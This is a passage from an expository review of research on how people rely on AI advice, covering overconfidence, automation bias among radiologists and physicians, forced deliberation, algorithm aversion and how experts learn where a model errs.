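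The tasks also differed in how much the person's evidence overlapped with the model's. A radiologist sees the same X-ray that the model is given, and one who is vaguely aware of this might give the model less weight as a rough correction for the overlap. In the fact-checking experiment, participants could search the web and the model couldn't. Their judgments were only weakly correlated with the model's, so giving it a low weight would have been harder to justify. Neither experiment included both amateurs and professionals, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from expertise.

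### Do people who overrate themselves reject more advice?

If overconfidence causes under-reliance, people who overrate themselves should reject more correct labels. *Knowing About Knowing* tested this on 249 online participants, who answered each multiple-choice logic question, saw the model's label, and could then change their answer. Half also saw highlighted passages meant to explain the label. The model was right on four questions in each batch of six. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

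| Self-estimate on the first batch | Final accuracy | Switched when they disagreed with the model | Ended up right when only the model was right at first (RAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves switched much less and missed most of the labels that could have corrected them. But rejecting advice could also have caused people to count as overrating themselves, because the estimates cover answers given after the advice. For example, two people might both expect to get four out of six. One accepts good advice and gets five, so the researchers classify her as underestimating herself. The other rejects it for an unrelated reason and gets only three, which makes her estimate too high, so they classify her as overestimating herself.

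Some participants then worked through four practice questions that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had overrated themselves, RAIR rose from 24% to 36%, but the rise was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Among those who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that these participants felt superior to the model because they had learned they were better than they thought.

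A simpler explanation is that people who did unusually well or badly on six questions were likely to score closer to average on the next six. Overall, participants who had the tutorial did no better or worse on the second six than those who didn't. The highlighted passages also made no difference to how much participants relied on the model. This is only weak evidence against the missing-reasons explanation, because highlighting shows which words influenced the model but doesn't explain why its answer follows from them.

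Ma and colleagues measured confidence before people saw the advice, which avoids the problem with the self-estimates. In their first study, 94 online participants predicted whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the model's label, and then gave a final answer. About half also saw the model's confidence. The worse participants' confidence matched their accuracy, the more they under-relied (correlation 0.40) and over-relied (0.34) on the model.

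These correlations may partly reflect skill. The researchers followed the traditional view and counted every wrong final answer as either over-reliance or under-reliance. Someone who is bad at the task will score high on both, and if she doesn't realize how bad she is, her confidence will also match her accuracy poorly.

### Teaching people how often they are wrong

Ma and colleagues next tried to correct people's confidence directly. They gave 241 participants the same task without a model. One group had to think of reasons each answer might be wrong, another could bet on its answers, and a third first completed a practice session with feedback on its accuracy and confidence. Compared with a control group, thinking of reasons and getting feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but betting did not. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their confidence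 as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs.

In the third study, 117 participants made the predictions with a model that showed its confidence, and 57 of them had the feedback session first. Those who had feedback more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the model. Their under-reliance on the model fell and their accuracy rose, but their over-reliance did not fall.

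This is the most direct evidence that correcting people's confidence in their own judgement can help them use a model better, but the feedback may also have taught them the task. All three methods had raised accuracy in the second study, where there was no model, and betting did so without improving calibration. Someone who gets better at predicting incomes will give fewer wrong final answers when the label is right, so her measured under-reliance will fall even if she treats the model exactly as before.

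*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the model's stated confidence and stayed there after the model was gone. This made most users' confidence a worse guide to their own accuracy. Even a model whose confidence is justified could therefore make people overconfident in their own judgement.

The best evidence among professionals comes from Martin's analysis of the radiologists. Those who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the model than equally accurate colleagues who did not. The analysis followed an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which online participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21. Less accurate participants also gained more from AI in that experiment, and among people of equal ability, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy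 gained more.

Martin's measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it is only the size of the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy. When he used a measure that does distinguish them, more overconfident radiologists still tended to gain less, but the relationship was no longer significant (*p* = 0.12). The results are therefore clearer evidence that knowing one's own accuracy is valuable than that overconfidence is why professionals waste a model's help.

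## Following the model when it is wrong

Professionals often accept a model's wrong labels, a tendency that medical researchers call automation bias. Overconfidence can explain why an expert rejects correct labels, but it should make her less likely to accept wrong ones. A dermatologist who overrates her own judgement has little reason to abandon a correct diagnosis of "benign" when the software labels the mole "melanoma".

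In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), Suresh, Lao and Liccardi asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and to tell similar-looking animals apart. Participants accepted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually performed correctly, and those who knew a lot about machine learning did so too.

### Four possible causes

Suppose the mole is benign, but the software labels it "melanoma" and the dermatologist makes the same diagnosis. She may have anchored on the label, meaning she started from the first opinion she saw and adjusted too little. She examined the mole as thoroughly as usual, but a slightly uneven border that she would normally have ignored looked suspicious.

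She may instead have searched less. If the software wrongly labels a melanoma "benign", she may glance at the middle of the mole, see nothing alarming and miss the dark patch at its edge. She may then follow the wrong label even if she reasons correctly about what she saw.

She may also have reached the right answer and then doubted it. Because the software is usually good and its answer differs from hers, she concludes that she must have missed something.

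Or she may have skipped a proper check to save effort, since it takes five minutes and the software is rarely wrong. But even when she is trying hard, she may search less of the image because a bright mark can draw her eyes away from everything else.

| Cause | If she answers before seeing the label | If mistakes cost her more | Where she looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Less over-reliance | Little change | The same places as without the label |
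| Searching less | Less over-reliance | Depends on why she stopped looking | Fewer places, especially unmarked ones |
| Doubting a correct view | Still happens, and shows up as a switch | Unclear | The right place, before she gives way |
| Saving effort | Less over-reliance, because she has already done the work | Less over-reliance | Fewer places, mostly when little is at stake |

Most studies of professionals count wrong final answers, which all four causes produce.

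### Radiologists shown the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of categories for findings on breast X-rays. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reports that the study counted participants as "very experienced" if they had worked as radiologists for at least 15 years.

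| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Bias score when the suggested category was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The gap between the two accuracy columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help radiologists got from correct ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on her own, 20 points of her 60-point gap would be help and 40 would be harm.

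The very experienced radiologists followed fewer of the wrong suggestions than the others and did at least as well when the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply ignoring the system. But they may have done better on the wrong suggestions only because they read mammograms better in general.

A smaller experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. All three groups did about equally well without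 AI, so the very experienced readers didn't resist the false marks because they were better at reading these scans. Each group had only three readers, however.

Experience seems to have helped less in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps of the areas its answer was based on. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category, which made the errors plausible. The least experienced radiologists' rate of automation bias fell from 41.7% with the AI alone to 20.0% with heatmaps. With heatmaps, the most experienced still made biased decisions on about one in six of the altered cases, only slightly less often than the least experienced.

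In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues found that good AI support helped the least experienced clinicians most, but that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. This happened even though their system gave probabilities for several diagnoses rather than just a label.

### Where readers look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without help, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The set contained many of Lunit's real mistakes, including 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

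For cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also paused on the images less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Taib and colleagues interpret this to mean that the readers searched less and so missed lesions. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, they also found that correct suggestions did not change readers' eye movements.

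The change in eye movements is tiny compared with the loss of accuracy. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so the difference is less than one pause per case. The missing pause may often have been one that would have fallen on the cancer, or readers may have looked straight at the cancer and decided that an unmarked shadow was probably harmless. Counting the cancers that readers looked at but didn't report could distinguish these possibilities, which an average over the whole image can't do.

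With AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the software had marked, compared with 21% without it. Automation bias would be expected to have the opposite effect. On one normal mammogram shown in AuntMinnie, the software made three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the software. The low scores may have reassured them.

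Readers therefore became less likely to call a woman back for tests, whether she had a cancer the software had missed or no cancer at all. Part of the drop in sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) may come from a general reluctance to recall patients in the second round, regardless of the image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern in another set of mammograms with unusually many cancers. AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) by 28%. Average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

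Searching less can be reasonable. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. A radiologist with a good model benefits from focusing on the areas it marks, but this also makes her more likely to miss cancers it doesn't mark.

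The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment still sometimes followed the model when it was wrong. The experiment included no novices, so we can't tell from it whether experience helped at all.

### Physicians given a chatbot's mistakes

A randomized trial tested whether training in AI protects doctors from following a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians had error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

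Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors mattered only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. Scores differed even though consulting the chatbot was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

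The trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. Even a physician who spotted every error would tend to score lower than a colleague who got useful help with the same case. The trial therefore can't show how many physicians gave up a diagnosis they would have got right alone. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that physicians can catch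 some of these errors when they are shown where to look. But a red light is also evidence that the recommendation is wrong, so the physicians who saw the lights may have deferred to the other models instead of checking more carefully.

There is less direct evidence that professionals doubt a correct view. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Self-doubt therefore seems to be one cause among several, as far as people can report their own reasons accurately.

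Readers also accept wrong opinions from colleagues, sometimes more readily than from AI. In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. When AI replaced the first reader in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that the second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high as when the opinion came from a person.

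### Less effort with a better model

If people accept wrong labels to save effort, they will probably check less as the model improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formalizes this argument. A worker gains less by paying attention when the AI is better, so a company may get worse decisions from its staff with an excellent AI than with a mediocre one.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. A random subset received a model's recommendations, and the quality of the model varied. The recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). Recruiters with the better model put in less effort. Those with the worse model were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard D3.

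Bayes' rule requires people to follow a better model more often, so doing so doesn't by itself prove that anything went wrong. Worse decisions do suggest a problem, and Collins quotes an account by Ethan Mollick in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Anchoring can't easily explain this unless people also anchor more strongly on a model they respect.

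*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 laypeople looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argue that people decide whether to check the AI's answer or simply accept it by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. In the experiment that varied pay, which had 114 participants, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more. They also accepted fewer when the researchers made the AI's answer easier to check.

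Higher pay didn't reduce double counting in Enke and Zimmermann's number puzzles. Double counting seems to be a mistake people don't notice, whereas accepting the AI's route through a maze is at least partly a choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the everyday example that people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

### Answering before seeing the label

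An expert who has to answer before seeing the label can't anchor on it and has to do some searching first, though she may still doubt herself afterwards. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI gave a probability for every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

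| Result | AI shown immediately | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, on less disputed findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, on less disputed findings | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

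Answering first made the radiologists more independent. They seemed to resist more of the AI's errors but benefit less from its correct answers, although the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so greater independence was not much of an advantage here. Answering first didn't measurably slow the radiologists down, but they felt that it did. They rated the AI's effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

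The red triangles made it possible to separate the effect of a label from the effect of a probability. A finding that the AI rates at 59% is hardly different from one at 60%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI immediately were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the cut-off than one just below it. Among those who answered before seeing the AI, the jump was 11 points. They changed hardly any answers after seeing it, so most of their jump must have some other cause, such as real differences between the findings. The effect of seeing the triangle early is probably closer to the 13-point difference between the groups than to 24 points.

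Anchoring alone doesn't explain why the two groups differed mainly on flagged findings that weren't medically urgent. The group that immediately saw the AI's output reported 76% of these, and the other group reported 65%. For urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists seem to have done their own work when a mistake could endanger the animal and relied on the triangles elsewhere, as one would expect if they were saving effort. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs a further test.

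Once radiologists had committed to an answer, they hardly ever changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which is about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI, so self-doubt can't have caused much over-reliance in this group. The lay participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment switched from right answers to wrong labels much more readily.

Recording an answer first may also anchor experts to it. Radiologists who had answered first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI didn't flag, they asked in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. If disagreement is a useful warning, answering first made them less responsive to it.

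### Forcing people to deliberate

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, one of which was to have them answer first. They analysed data from 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI made a suggestion and explained it, but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

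Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table gives the share of meals for which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Only those on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

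Forced deliberation more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but accuracy was still far below the 49% that people achieved without the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also benefited less from correct suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to about 67%.

The three methods didn't differ significantly. If anchoring on the suggestion were the main cause of the errors, one might expect answering first to work best, because only that method guarantees that people have their own answer before they see the suggestion. A 30-second delay only gives them time to form one. The similar results fit better with the explanation that people follow the model to save effort, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

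Participants found systems more complex when those systems forced them to deliberate. The more they trusted or liked a system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by asking doctors which version they preferred might therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to compare people who enjoy demanding mental work with those who don't. When the AI was wrong, forced deliberation helped both groups pick the right ingredient to remove. Accuracy rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. But when participants also had to choose the best replacement, only the first group improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. The second group went from 3% to 6%.

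### Rare errors and costly checks

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in software it used every day. It was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, half of the cases in the trials with physicians, and 28 of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues used. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that Dratsch and colleagues simulated their system, so they measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a real product.

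Accepting an occasional error may even be the right policy. Suppose the dermatologist can either accept every label or check every label. Checking is worthwhile if

*e* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *r* × *L*

Here *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, *q* is the chance that a check corrects a wrong label, *r* is the chance that it makes her reject a right one, *L* is the loss from a wrong answer, and *c* is the loss from doing the check. Suppose her checks correct half of the wrong labels and lead her to reject 2% of the right ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 lesions.

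| Wrong labels | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels rejected | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 10 | 240 |
| 300 | 150 | 14 | 136 |
| 20 | 10 | about 20 | about −10 |

At the error rates in the experiments, she should check the model's labels. If only 2% of them are wrong, the same checks lower her accuracy even if they take no time. She could do better by checking only the labels that seem doubtful, and she might accept some loss of accuracy to avoid missing a melanoma.

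The professionals in these experiments didn't know how many errors to expect, and what they did know may have misled them. If a radiologist initially considers every level of reliability equally likely and then sees a system make ten correct suggestions in a row, she should expect the next to be right about 92% of the time. Dratsch and colleagues' system was right on only 70% of the mammograms that followed. In the set that Taib and colleagues used, the software had judged 20 cases to be clear, and 14 of them contained cancer. Readers can reasonably relax when the software finds nothing in ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, but not with this set.

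Doctors may not be harder to mislead in practice. Rare errors do less harm in total, but a radiologist may be more likely to accept a given error if she hasn't seen one for months, since frequent errors should make people suspicious. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham followed did reject fewer of the software's flags over time.

Whether it is sensible to skip a check also depends on whom a mistake would harm, because a compromise that seems reasonable to the person doing the work can be bad for others. A recruiter saves time by accepting a recommendation, but if it is a bad one, her employer gets the wrong candidate. A radiologist who reads scans faster may miss a patient's cancer.

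In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, which Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that an update to the AI or the mammography machine can change how well the system performs, and that experienced radiologists who are used to good results may not notice. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

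## Learning where the model errs

If the dermatologist knew that her software often mislabels lesions on the feet, she could examine those more carefully and accept most of its other labels. An expert needs to know where a model errs to decide case by case when to follow it. She can rely partly on her own confidence, but it doesn't show which lesions the software tends to mislabel. She can learn that only by finding out when the software was wrong, which is a slow way to learn.

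### Four errors in 200 cases

Suppose the software labels 200 lesions and gets 20 of them wrong, and the errors have a clear pattern. The dermatologist learns the true diagnosis for a fifth of the lesions. If those are a fair sample, she finds out about roughly four of the errors.

| Lesions | Number | Error rate | Errors | Errors she can expect to find out about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the feet | 40 | 30% | 12 | 2.4 |
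| Elsewhere | 160 | 5% | 8 | 1.6 |

The software is six times as likely to be wrong about a foot, but she has a 42% chance of learning of at least as many errors elsewhere. To notice the pattern, she would also have to remember how many correct labels she had confirmed in each group, which people rarely keep track of.

She may also see patterns that aren't there. If half of all lesions have some feature, such as belonging to a male patient, there is a one in eight chance that four errors will either all have it or all lack it. If she considers ten such features, unrelated to each other, there is a 74% chance that at least one will seem to explain all four errors.

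The feedback experts get in practice is less informative than a random sample of cases would be. A doctor seldom orders a biopsy for a mole that she and the software both consider benign, so she learns about false alarms but hardly ever about melanomas that both of them missed. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of college admissions, where nobody finds out how a rejected student would have done.

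### Stated and observed accuracy

The most obvious substitute for knowing where a model errs is its overall accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how laypeople use this figure. In their first experiment, 1,994 online participants read about people at a speed-dating event and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. They answered, saw a model's label, and could then change their answer. Some were told one figure for the model's accuracy on earlier data (60%, 70%, 90% or 95%), and others were told nothing. Everyone saw the same labels. After 20 of the 40 cases, participants learned their own score and the model's score, which was 80% for everyone.

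Participants switched to the model's label more often when its stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before they saw the scores and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference. In a later experiment with 1,042 people, the researchers varied the accuracy that participants observed in the first half, and those who saw a more accurate model followed it more in the second half.

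People seem to have compared the model's score with their own. Even those who had been told to expect 95% agreed with the model more often after learning that it had scored 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model, so most had just learned that it had outperformed them.

This is a sensible response, but 20 cases are weak evidence. A model that gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 58% to 92%. A figure from a large test is more precise, but it may not apply to the cases at hand. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) warns that accuracy measured on one dataset is an unreliable guide when the model is used on cases unlike its training data.

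Even if the dermatologist knew the software's exact overall accuracy, she would know only how often to follow it, not that she should treat its predictions for a foot differently from those for a face.

### Agreement as a cue to reliability

People who haven't been told a model's accuracy can judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin tested this with the same speed-dating task and three invented models. They chose 20 cases on which most people confidently gave the same answer, although that answer was wrong in six. All three models got 14 cases right but differed in how often they agreed with the majority.

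| Model | Cases on which it agreed with the majority | Correct labels | Majority errors it could have corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Medium agreement | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| High agreement | 20 | 14 | 0 |

The 301 participants received no feedback. They then judged ten harder cases, for which all three models gave the same labels. People who had used the high-agreement model switched to the model's label more often than users of the low-agreement model, by about half a standard deviation. They also accepted more wrong labels. Yet the high-agreement model could not have helped anyone who answered like the majority, because it made all six of the majority's mistakes.

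Agreement can be a good cue. If two parties choose between two labels and their errors are independent, they agree at the rate

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

where *p* and *q* are their accuracies. A dermatologist who is right 90% of the time would agree with 85%-accurate software on 78% of lesions and with 60%-accurate software on 58%, so she could tell the two apart. If she were right only half the time, she would agree with both on 50%. And if the software makes the same mistakes as she does, it will agree with her more often than its accuracy warrants. An expert who judges software this way will tend to prefer a program that shares her blind spots to one that could correct them.

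In a second experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate. Its accuracy then affected how often they followed it, while their earlier agreement with it had no detectable effect overall. A hospital could therefore reduce people's reliance on agreement with little effort by publishing accuracy figures, although these don't show which labels are wrong.

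### Algorithm aversion

Feedback on individual errors can also make people less willing to use a good model. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 students and online workers in total. In the first, participants predicted the percentile at which business-school applicants had later ranked in their class. Some saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

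People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own results were not significantly less confident in themselves than people who had seen none.

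The task made the model look bad. Judging by the bonuses in the first study, its forecasts fell within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for people. Participants therefore saw it miss often, and some had probably expected it to be nearly perfect. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would leave a different impression. Participants also had to choose one forecaster for the whole batch, so we can't tell from these studies how a dermatologist would treat the next label after seeing a wrong one.

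Later work makes the aversion look less general. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. This remedy suits numbers better than labels, because a label such as "melanoma" can't be adjusted slightly. Logg (2019) points out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although other researchers cite it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. According to Yin and colleagues, people in Logg's own experiments trusted predictions more when they believed an algorithm had made them, though the effect was weaker when the alternative was their own prediction.

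In Yin and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants followed the model more after learning that it had been wrong on a fifth of the cases. They saw only a total score and never learned which labels were wrong. A list of individual mistakes may put people off more than a percentage does, but the dermatologist needs that list to learn where the software fails.

### A model that overpredicts one disease

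Some errors follow a pattern that people can notice without feedback. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 laypeople diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with a model's label. Each participant used two models, diagnosing 60 patients with each. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which dengue was far more common than the other two, so it output "dengue" too often. They selected the patients so that each model was right on exactly half.

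| Model | Switched to a correct label when wrong (RAIR) | Kept a correct answer when the label was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 55% | 58% |
| Unbalanced | 12% | 75% |

With the unbalanced model, participants resisted more wrong labels but rejected nearly nine in ten of the labels that could have corrected them. The researchers suggest that people noticed the systematic error and stopped relying on the model, even when it was right.

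But participants had a good reason to reject the label "dengue". The instructions described dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, while the patients came from synthetic data in which the three diseases were equally common. Someone who believed the instructions should have rejected most dengue labels, and the study would have counted this as under-reliance whenever the patient had dengue.

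The researchers also studied base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common each category is. Before seeing any label, participants using the balanced model diagnosed dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they diagnosed a cold. The researchers conclude that people did not neglect the base rate in this comparison, because they chose dengue significantly less often than a cold. But 63 to 100 looks like severe neglect, given how rare the instructions said dengue was and how nonspecific the symptoms were.

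As participants worked through the cases with the unbalanced model, they diagnosed dengue more often, even before seeing the model's label. With the balanced model, they diagnosed it less often. People can apparently distrust a model's individual labels and still pick up from them a mistaken sense of how common a disease is. The experiment was small, and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so this finding needs further testing.

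### Trivia players with AI teammates

Experts may learn faster when feedback is quick and errors follow recognizable topics. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organized two tournaments for 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. Before each round, each team picked two AI systems from a pool. On some questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw each system's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The players had much more information than a predicted label, and they weren't choosing from a fixed list.

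The teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end, more than the 77.6% they would have got by always picking the better of the two AI answers. They missed 3.9% of their chances to be corrected, and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right. These averages don't show the large difference between confident and unsure teams.

| Team's first answer | Missed a correct AI answer | Abandoned a correct answer of its own |
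|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| All | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |

In most cases where a team could be corrected, it was unsure and so had little reason to reject help. Confident teams that were wrong kept their answer about one time in six. The measure of under-reliance is also lenient, because it counts only teams that kept their first answer and leaves out those that switched to the wrong AI's answer.

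About half of the missed corrections came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Teams failed to switch in 64.5% of these. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but an AI's agreement was usually a good sign. An AI agreed with the team in 604 of the 666 cases in which the team was right. A team that treats agreement as evidence will sometimes be wrong, and these 31 cases include only those in which the team's answer was wrong.

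The players also improved. When the two systems disagreed, how often teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Part of this rise may be recovery from an unlucky start, since 27.1% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and each round had different questions. Teams also learned which systems were good. In the in-person tournament, the order in which they picked systems correlated at 0.76 with the points those systems earned.

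But the players seldom relied on what they had learned about a system. When they revised an answer without agreement between the systems to guide them, they used their own knowledge of the subject in about 75% of cases and were right in 91% of those. They relied on a system's reputation in about 4% of cases and were right in 69% of those. Being able to recognize a good answer seems to have helped them more than knowing where each system tends to fail, and an expert who sees only a label has less to go on when judging whether an answer is good.

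### When a more accurate model makes the pair worse

According to Gor and colleagues, Bansal, Nushi and others found in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that teams do better when people understand an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even if the AI is no more accurate. An expert can gain more from this understanding when the AI's errors follow a rule simple enough to learn.

Two programs might each get 180 of 200 lesions right, with the first making all 20 of its errors on the 40 lesions that are on feet and the second making its errors at random. The dermatologist is right on 80% of lesions of every kind and can't tell which of her own answers are doubtful. She can get 160 + 32 = 192 right with the first program by following its label everywhere except on feet, but with the second she can do no better than copy every label and get 180. Errors that followed a complicated rule, such as "wrong on the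 feet of patients over 60 if the photograph is dark", would in practice help her little more than random errors, because she would never see enough examples to discover the rule.

Even a simple rule helps only while it remains true. Suppose the developer updates the first program. The new version labels every lesion on the feet correctly, but it has only a 50% chance of correctly labeling each of 20 lesions on the face that the old version got right.

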